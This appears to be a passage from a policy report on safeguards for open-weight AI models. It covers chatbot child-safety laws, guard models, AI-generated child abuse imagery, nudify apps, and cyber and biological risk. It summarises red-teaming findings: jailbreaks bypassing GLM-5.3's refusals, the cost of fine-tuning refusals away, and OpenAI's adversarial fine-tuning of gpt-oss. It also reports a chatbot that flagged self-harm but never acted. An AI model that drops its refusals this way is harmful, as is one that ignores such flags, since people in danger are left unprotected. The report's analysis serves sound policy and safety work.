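| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Age checks, protective defaults, limits on content | Prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Suicide protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Attorney general |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | Ban on a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s | Attorney general |
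| Oregon and Washington | January 2027 | Similar to SB 243, plus limits on designs that keep users hooked | Individuals |

Private lawsuits matter because an attorney general has limited staff and will usually go after big companies first. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) identifies a trend toward letting individuals sue for fixed damages, citing Oregon and Washington. But New York's attorney general has stronger remedies. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties under the law signed on 28 October could include shutting the chatbot down and destroying its data.

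The definitions are still in dispute. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, the duties could fall mainly on smaller companies, which have less money to meet them.

### Deployers that the law can't reach

A legal duty works on a company that can be identified, has money to pay damages and wants to keep its customers. Most careless deployers that sell apps fit this description, since they have no reason to hide. In the inequality, q is not negligible for these companies, but it is close to zero for an anonymous deployer, so even very large damages barely affect the anonymous deployer's decision.

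Many deployers are anonymous without trying to be. SentinelLABS couldn't determine what kind of network 16 to 19% (depending on the method) of the open Ollama servers were on. Even when it could, a home broadband address doesn't identify the server's owner. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but often nobody has similar power over a computer in somebody's house.

Location also makes enforcement harder. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of the open servers are in China. SB 243 covers foreign operators with users in California, but winning a case against one achieves little if it has no money or staff in the United States. A foreign company that sells through an American app store or payment service still has that business to lose, but a free website run from abroad may have no such business, and teenagers who dislike the new limits on American apps can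 open it in a browser. Gomes similarly expects restrictions on the models themselves to push people towards places with less oversight unless they have a supervised alternative.

### Who should carry the duty

SB 243 places the duty on the deployer, as developers do when they publish optional tools and advise companies to use them. The objection is that this leaves the work to the people least able to do it. SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion", in which "accountability diffuses downward into thousands of home networks and server closets" while everyone depends on models from a few laboratories. A two-person company can't afford specialists in self-harm and child safety, as Meta or OpenAI can, and it may not know how much guard models differ in quality.

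Developers answer that only the deployer knows who the users are and what the product is for. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, supports them by treating safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. A tool for crime writers and a homework helper need different rules about violence, and a developer who publishes weights can't know which one someone will build. The developer also can't check a user's age or contact a parent.

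The developers are right about who should set the rules, but that doesn't justify leaving a filter out of the starting code. Almost no product needs a chatbot that encourages suicide. A developer could publish sample code with a suitable guard model already running, report how well it works with the main model, and let deployers change the policy or remove the filter. Some would remove it immediately, for good or bad reasons. The rest would start with protection chosen by people who had tested it, though it would use extra memory and raise some false alarms.

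According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling deployers about the risks, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

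## Harm to children from apps and from abusers

"Harm to minors" covers two problems that need different solutions. A homework app might give a teenager dangerous advice. Its owner would like to prevent that, so they have a reason to run a filter. An adult might also run an image model at home to make sexual abuse material of children, and that person has a reason not to use a filter.

The table compares both cases with a third, in which a pupil uses a "nudify" app to turn a photograph of a classmate into a fake nude.

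| | Teenager using a homework app | Adult making abuse images at home | Pupil using a nudify app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | The app company | The adult | The nudify company |
| Who intends the harm? | Nobody | The adult | The pupil, and the company profits from it |
| Who would have to switch the filter on? | The app company | The adult | The nudify company |
| Would they? | Probably, if it is cheap or the law requires it | No | No, because it would end the business |

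### OpenAI's policies for teenagers

Companies with young users need stricter content rules than most, and in March 2026 OpenAI published some for them. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six areas that the rules cover: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services.

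Each policy is a written prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, so the app company doesn't have to train a model. The company's code sends the policy to the model with each message or reply, then acts on the verdict. The same prompts work with other reasoning models, and a company can also run them over saved conversations to find what it has missed.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the rules. A policy on harmful body ideals, for example, has to distinguish a question about training for a race from a request for ways to hide skipped meals. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because they need to know both the subject and AI. A free policy therefore gives a small company rules it probably couldn't have written itself.

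Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, and everyone.ai advised OpenAI on what its teen safety policies should cover and how to treat borderline cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* describes everyone.ai as an AI safety consultancy. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the policies help set a "meaningful safety floor".

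OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't guarantee teenagers' safety. They leave out some of the policies and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI urges deployers to adapt them and add other protections, such as user controls and monitoring.

None of the six areas is suicide or self-harm, which a companion app badly needs to handle. California's SB 243 in effect requires such apps to recognise suicidal users, and a deployer that installed only the six policies could lack the means to do so. It would need a separate self-harm policy, or a guard model such as Llama Guard 4 that already has a category for it.

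Cost shouldn't deter many companies. Waibl and colleagues paid about $80 per million prompts to run gpt-oss-safeguard. At that rate, running the six policies as separate checks, which should be slightly more accurate than combining them, would cost about $480 per million messages. A homework app with 10,000 messages a day would pay about $5 a day. An app with a million messages a day would pay about $175,000 a year, enough to make it look for a cheaper first filter.

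OpenAI's announcement includes no detection rates for the policies, so it is harder to say how well they work. In Waibl and colleagues' independent test, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89% of harmful prompts, but those were plain requests that would be harmful at any age. The teen policies have to pick out material that is harmful mainly because the reader is a teenager, which is probably harder. A deployer could get a better estimate by asking people who work with teenagers to label a few hundred messages from its own app and comparing their labels with the model's.

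### Age, dependence and long conversations

A deployer can't use the policies to identify which users are teenagers. OpenAI uses age prediction in its own products, but a small company may have only a birth date that the user typed in.

Suppose one user in ten is a teenager, and an app classifies both teenagers and adults correctly 90% of the time. Of 1,000 users, it would apply the teen rules to 90 of the 100 teenagers and 90 of the 900 adults. Half the people under the teen rules would be adults, and ten teenagers would get the adult version. If the teen filter caught 89% of forbidden content, it would stop about 80% of that content from reaching teenagers (0.9 × 0.89).

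A homework app can avoid the problem by applying the teen rules to everyone, since few adults would use it for violent roleplay or other content those rules restrict. A companion app for adults would lose customers if it did the same.

Dependence is difficult to catch with a content rule because each message may be harmless. A chatbot that tells a lonely fifteen-year-old it enjoys talking to her hasn't broken any of the six policies. If it says so every night for three months, while she stops seeing her friends, it may be harming her. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist at everyone.ai, calls content policies "an important first step". Her organisation has written an initial policy on chatbot behaviour, aimed at risks such as exclusivity and overreliance. To enforce such a policy, a deployer has to look at many conversations together and often has to change the product, for example by removing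 notifications that prompt the user to return.

In long conversations, a safeguard may also detect a problem without acting on it. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of intensive conversations with the chatbot. According to court filings, ChatGPT mentioned suicide more than 1,200 times in those conversations and flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm content, but never ended a session or alerted anyone. In the other cases, plaintiffs blame the chatbot for three more suicides and four episodes of psychosis. OpenAI responded in late 2025 by introducing parental controls and age prediction.

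These allegations concern a closed model that OpenAI runs itself, so open weights played no part. But if the filings are right, the classifier worked in Raine's case, and OpenAI didn't respond adequately. A deployer that installs gpt-oss-safeguard but only logs its classifications could fail in the same way.

Although repeated attempts help a fraudster get past a filter, repeated messages make a user in distress easier to detect, because one flag can be enough to alert the company. Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of self-harm prompts in Waibl and colleagues' tests. If its misses were independent, five such messages would produce at least one flag more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.994). The real figure is probably lower, because someone who only hints at suicide may hint in the same way each time.

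Deciding what to do next is harder, and a better classifier would not solve that problem. The app can show a helpline number, but a teenager who has ignored it twenty times will probably ignore it again. Ending the session might leave him alone at the worst moment. The company could pass the conversation to a trained person or contact a parent, but a small company may have nobody on duty at three in the morning and no parent's address.

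Some teenagers also want what the filter blocks. The Next Web notes that users, including teenagers, have repeatedly got around safety features through persistence and creative prompting. A fourteen-year-old who finds romantic roleplay blocked can also try another app the same evening. The earlier calculation for consumer apps assumed that blocked users don't go elsewhere. If half of these teenagers did, the filter would prevent only half as much of this harm as calculated.

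### Abuse images made at home

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

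The number of still images has since risen too. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation confirmed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

That comparison is with 2025, which was a low year for still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 14% more images and videos in total for 2025 than for 2024. Since almost none of the 2024 material was video, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025, if the foundation counted the same way in both years. Even so, the foundation found still images at a rate about 80% higher in early 2026 than in 2024.

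The figures measure what analysts found, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. They leave out material people keep on their own computers or exchange over encrypted networks, and the foundation believes the true scale is larger.

The foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run on the offender's own machine, accept any prompt and lack meaningful moderation. Casper and colleagues also write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. They cite the foundation's earlier work among their sources, so the two statements aren't fully independent.

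Stable Diffusion's users could switch off its filters, and offenders also modify models. They share small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that change what a model produces without changing its original weights. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some built to reproduce identified victims. One survivor, whom the foundation calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on the images of her abuse and can keep making new images of her.

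Analysts have also seen offenders warn one another against cloud services, and some forums ban members who try to use them. The offenders say they worry that a company could keep records and identify them. A host that keeps records can therefore deter these people even when its filter is poor.

The warnings come from particular dark-web communities that care strongly about anonymity, and other people are less careful. The foundation reports that a single application can now produce abuse images with little effort or technical knowledge, and that sellers advertise such images on the ordinary web. Filters at companies that rent out image models may well stop some of these less careful people.

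### Training data and testing before release

Developers can make abuse images harder to produce by controlling what a model learns. The first step is to remove existing abuse images from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as a widely accepted safety measure.

Keeping sexual images of children out of the training data isn't enough on its own. As the foundation explains, a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity can combine the two. A developer therefore has to keep out sexual images of adults as well, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. That makes the model useless for lawful sexual images of adults, which some customers want.

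Filtering training data probably protects less against abuse images than it did in biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were hard to retrain mainly because expert biological text is expensive to assemble. Offenders already have abuse images, and the foundation's analysts often see them exchange collections to use in training models. Filtering still raises the effort for someone without such a collection, and it protects an honest company running the model from producing these images by accident.

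Developers can't easily test whether their models can generate such images, because generating one is a crime in the UK. The British government has moved to let authorised bodies, such as the foundation, test models for this ability. The tests would be most valuable for open-weight models, if done before release.

Hannah Swirsky, the foundation's head of policy, wants companies to go further. Pandey quotes her as saying they must "build tools which cannot be abused this way". A company that keeps its model on its own machines can get fairly close to that standard, but a developer who publishes an image model's weights can't, because somebody else can add what the developer left out. Taken literally, her demand would rule out publishing capable image models. Some people would accept that to protect children, but it would also take the models away from artists and researchers, and do nothing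 about the models already on people's computers.

### Laws against the tools

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence covers both an add-on file on a laptop and a website that runs one. The Home Office said Britain would be the first country with such a law, according to the BBC's *AI-generated child sex abuse images targeted with new laws*.

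The offence covers only tools made or adapted to produce abuse images, so it seems to leave out general image models that an offender could misuse. A company that publishes an ordinary image model with an optional filter has probably committed no crime. But someone who adapts that model to produce abuse images, which the filter can't prevent, commits the offence even before generating any images.

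The Act protects people who can prove they had no reason to suspect what they possessed or supplied. It also exempts work to prevent or investigate crime.

Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but in August the official text still marked this offence as not yet in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. Pandey wrote in October that the government had already made it illegal to adapt a model for this purpose, but didn't say when the offence took effect. Creating or possessing the images themselves is already a crime in the UK, whatever tool the offender used.

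Other countries are less strict about the tools. According to the foundation, no US federal law explicitly covered them as of March 2026, though prosecutors could charge people who produced the images. A US district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. The European Union was still negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, possessing or distributing models designed for this purpose. An offender in Britain could therefore download a file from a country where hosting it isn't clearly illegal.

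Model-sharing sites can remove these files, and the British law gives them a reason to. Under the Act, an online service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. An ordinary supplier has to prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was. The difference protects a site that hosts millions of files from prosecution over one it has never examined, but it also gives the site little incentive to check files before somebody complains.

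As with other models, a takedown doesn't affect existing copies. The foundation points out that these add-ons are small enough for offenders to share easily in private.

Police then have to find the people who hold these models. A possession offence helps because officers who seize a computer can bring a charge over the model alone, even if the owner has deleted every image. But they need a reason to seize the computer first, and someone who makes images at home and shares them with nobody leaves very little evidence to justify a seizure.

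There are more chances to catch an offender who shares images. Many websites use hash matching, which compares an uploaded picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that new rules from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, extend the technique to more sites, including pornography services. Hash matching can slow the spread of an AI-generated image once an analyst has added it to the list of known images. It can't recognise a new image, and an image model can make one in seconds.

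### Nudify apps

Like the maker of a homework app, a nudify company runs a model for other people, but it sells fake nudes. A free guard model could recognise its customers' requests, but the company won't install one voluntarily because blocking those requests would leave it with nothing to sell.

Unlike an offender at home, though, it needs customers, so it has to advertise, take payments and keep a website or app running. Each of these gives the authorities a way to find it or cut it off.

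On 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act began to ban AI-generated child abuse material and AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material. These safeguards can include safe prompt design or abuse detection.

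A company that offers a general image editor must therefore now include some kind of filter. A nudify company can comply only by giving up its main feature. The obligations of someone who publishes an image model's weights are less clear. Regulators may have to decide whether a file of weights is an "AI system" and whether a safeguard that the user can remove counts as adequate.

Britain has acted more directly. A government factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act says it is now a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer nudification tools. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Home Office issued guidance on the offence to police in October 2026, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

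A separate nudification offence is useful because it doesn't require prosecutors to show that a company made its app for creating child abuse images. They might otherwise struggle to show this if the company said it built the app for pictures of adults, even if half its customers were schoolchildren.

### Pupils who use them on classmates

Many of those customers seem to be school students. The foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of fake sexual images across more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. South Korea then made it a crime even to possess or view such images.

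British children are also reporting more fakes. Under-18s can use the service Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports about images that children believed someone had faked, about double the rate in 2025, when it received 397 in the whole year (CADE Project, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*). Some of the images may come from ordinary photo editing, so the rise doesn't measure AI use alone.

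A pupil who does this intends harm, or at least doesn't care about it, but he usually depends on a company to run the model and doesn't hold the weights himself. If the app disappears, he may not know how to install an image model, or may not bother. Laws and takedowns aimed at nudify companies should therefore prevent more harm by pupils than by committed adult offenders. They will work less well against organised groups like those in South Korea, where one capable member can make images for the others.

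A filter helps when a pupil tries to undress a photograph of a real person in an ordinary image app, whose owner doesn't want it used this way. The filter can block the request, and most pupils can't switch it off. Whether they then move to a nudify app depends on how easily they can find one.

Children who make or share AI-generated abuse images can also be prosecuted, though prison is rarely the aim, and the authorities can use youth cautions and similar measures to keep them out of court. The Youth Justice Legal Centre lists the "undressing" of classmates as one of the two situations in which lawyers mostly encounter such images. The Internet Watch Foundation's guidance for professionals who work with children tells staff to treat a fake nude of a pupil like any other abuse image and report it at once to the person responsible for safeguarding. Staff don't have to work out whether AI made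 it, which avoids a delay while the picture spreads. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the Act gives online services 48 hours to take down intimate images.

### App stores that list them

An app store decides whether a thirteen-year-old can easily install an app, but it can't switch on a filter inside the app because it doesn't run the app's model.

App stores often know more about what they host than model-sharing sites do. Staff who review an app before listing it have probably seen what it does, and its name and advertising may make its purpose obvious. Under the Act's rule for child abuse image generators, a service loses its protection if it knew what it was storing. A store that had reviewed such a tool would find it much harder to claim ignorance than a site where anyone can upload a file.

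A developer could still present a nudify app as a harmless photo editor and reveal the feature later, or offer the feature only on a website. Removing the app would stop people who browse the store from finding it there, but a pupil who already had the web address could keep using the site until the authorities acted against the company.

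## Deliberate weapons development and cyberattack

Opt-in safeguards do almost nothing to stop someone who wants to spread a disease or shut down a hospital's computers, because that person can download a model, run it in private and leave out every optional filter. An attacker also needs no customers or website, unlike a nudify company, which the authorities can find because it has to advertise and take payments.

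A filter that stops most bad advice in a homework app prevents most of the harm, because each failure affects one user or a few. But a single successful attempt to build a weapon that could kill thousands may do more damage than all the failed attempts would have done together. Suppose 100 people try to build one, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If optional filters stopped ten of the 100, that chance would fall only to about 60%. Stopping fifty would lower it to about 39%, and stopping ninety to about 10%.

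Safeguards therefore have to apply to most of these people to make much difference, and an optional filter applies only to those who use someone else's service.

### People who use whatever is at hand

Some people who intend harm won't bother to look for an unfiltered model. A student who wants to knock his school's network offline may ask the chatbot on his phone and give up when it refuses.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model, released in June 2026, refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI added jailbreaks that anyone can find online. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on known software flaws, which CAISI gave it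 without stating a bad purpose.

GLM-5.2 thus refuses requests that state a harmful purpose but helps with similar work described neutrally. Beginners probably reveal their purpose more often, because they don't know the technical steps and have to explain what they want. An experienced criminal can break the job into routine steps.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured how readily and fully the models answered, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

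CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and left the trained refusals in place. CAISI writes that people who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

A safeguard's effect on impulsive people also depends on how long the crime takes. A beginner might attempt a cyberattack in an evening if an AI agent does most of the work. Making a biological weapon takes months of laboratory work, and anyone who perseveres that long will probably also find a model that doesn't refuse. Default safeguards are therefore likely to stop more amateur hackers than amateur weapon makers, even though developers' main worry in biology is that models will help amateurs.

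### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI rates a model as "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether an attacker with the weights could raise the model to that level.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and, with a little adjustment, didn't reduce its general ability.

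Wallace and colleagues next trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. They gave it a web browser and a mix of public and private question sets. They also had another model insert errors into real laboratory instructions, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has, so the result should be an upper estimate of what a novice could get from the model.

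They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that doesn't refuse, and with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that rarely appears in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
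| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing experiments whose instructions aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |

For TroubleshootingBench, experts with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The model had to diagnose the mistake. This is closer to real laboratory work than an exam is, though it is still a written test. The modified gpt-oss scored higher than the human experts on the long-answer test but lower at debugging protocols.

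SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested the models on five simulated networks, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed one without hints. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

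An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws on his own machine. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably get him detected.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and, according to OpenAI, concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that it might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, without advancing it substantially.

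OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did not count the model's refusals, or the filters OpenAI recommends to deployers, as evidence that the release was safe. This is the right way to test a model against attackers who hold the weights, because it measures what the model can do after they have removed every safeguard they can.

The attack may still have been too weak, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. There may have been little to restore, since OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets and gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without those cuts. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so gpt-oss's lead over them is probably smaller than it looks.

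### Small steps that add up

OpenAI could do little about misuse of gpt-oss after releasing it, so it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to the harmful help available from existing models. This is reasonable when assessing a single model, because keeping gpt-oss private protects nobody if the same help is already available elsewhere.

But every developer can make the same argument, and the next one will count gpt-oss among the models already available. If ten releases in a row each raised the best open-weight score by three points, none would look like a large step, but together they would raise it by thirty. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and said developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They also expected that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach High capability.

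A year later, open-weight models were much more capable. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI's 2025 result is therefore very weak evidence about whether a current open-weight model is safe to release.

### GLM-5.3 before and after the download

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights after finding the model unexpectedly good at hacking. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected with more post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so the company must have expected some improvement, even if the speed surprised it.

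Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more safety work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

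The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). How much of each protection remained depends on where it ran.

| Protection | Where it works | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests | Software around the model | Works only if the new deployer runs something similar |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Software around the model | Works only if the new deployer does it, and Z.ai sees nothing |
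| Verified access to sensitive functions | Z.ai's accounts | No longer controls who uses the downloaded model |
| Training to reject malicious tasks | The weights | Comes with the model until someone removes it |
| Two-week delay | Z.ai's release schedule | Over, though any repairs made in that time remain |

Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's own refusals were then the only safeguard against malicious users who had the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested those refusals for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of that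 difference comes from access, since outsiders can't edit the weights of a model that Anthropic keeps on its own machines.

### The price of removing refusals

Anthropic also measured what it costs to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that it took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, or roughly $4,400. The modified model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200.

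That is more than an impulsive teenager will spend, but a criminal gang or a government can easily afford it. Most people won't have to pay it, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

Stripped models aren't always as good as the originals. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, writes that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and in many cases makes them perform worse. Anthropic's result shows that a capable team can avoid obvious damage, at least on science questions. It doesn't show that every stripped version on Hugging Face is as good, or that the model kept all of its skill at long hacking tasks. An amateur who downloads the first one they find may get a worse model without knowing it.

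Running the model is also an obstacle, because it requires at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. But someone who rents a bare machine and installs the model on it avoids the filters a hosting service might apply.

Vonk notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But CAISI, which does not sell models, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" in its own assessment that September.

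Anthropic's and CAISI's findings about GLM-5.3's ability roughly agree, although their scores look different. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. On the same benchmark, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% and the best American model 100%, and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. The two scored the tests differently, since CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Mythos Preview was about five months old when Anthropic published its comparison, so a model that nearly equals it is several months behind the newest ones, which is roughly what CAISI found.

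### How long closed models stay ahead

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap with the previous model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

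The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

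The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody is defending them and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A company with a good security team might catch an attacker that does well in AISI's tests, though a small business or a village school might not.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long run on one of these networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for the DeepSeek model's weaker performance.

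Later releases fit the pattern, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

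AISI calls the gap a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before everyone else gets similar abilities without the same safeguards. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the four-month window by about an eighth.

### How much is known about biology

AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities, and there is much less evidence on biology. To measure uplift properly, researchers would have to give some novices an open-weight model and others only the internet, then compare their performance on harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. Written tests such as OpenAI's are a substitute, but they don't measure whether someone who has the right answer can also keep a cell culture alive.

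Indirect evidence suggests that the risk has grown since 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. CAISI's comparison puts GLM-5.2 level with an OpenAI model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. General ability doesn't guarantee skill in virology, and Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on less biology. Still, a model that strong would probably help a novice more than gpt-oss did.

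GLM-5.2's greater willingness to answer sensitive questions matters mainly for people who use the model as Z.ai released it. Someone who has removed the refusals will get answers either way, and then the accuracy of those answers is what matters.

A developer deciding today whether to release a model can't rely on last year's tests. It would have to run a study like OpenAI's on the model it plans to release, which takes biologists and a large computing budget. A developer that publishes only a refusal rate has measured only a safeguard that an attacker can remove.

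### Few serious attacks so far

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that warnings about models such as GLM-5.3 went beyond what had happened so far, because few serious attacks had followed.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicted immediate disaster. Warnings date back at least to June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper. If cheap access to a capable model were all that criminals lacked, one would expect some results by the autumn.

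But an autumn without a known attack is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 hasn't increased the risk. If the model caused one additional serious attack every six months on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in its first two months would be about 72% (e^(−2/6)). Even at one attack a month, the chance would be 14%. Victims can also take months to notice an intrusion, and investigators can't tell from a stolen database which model the thief used.

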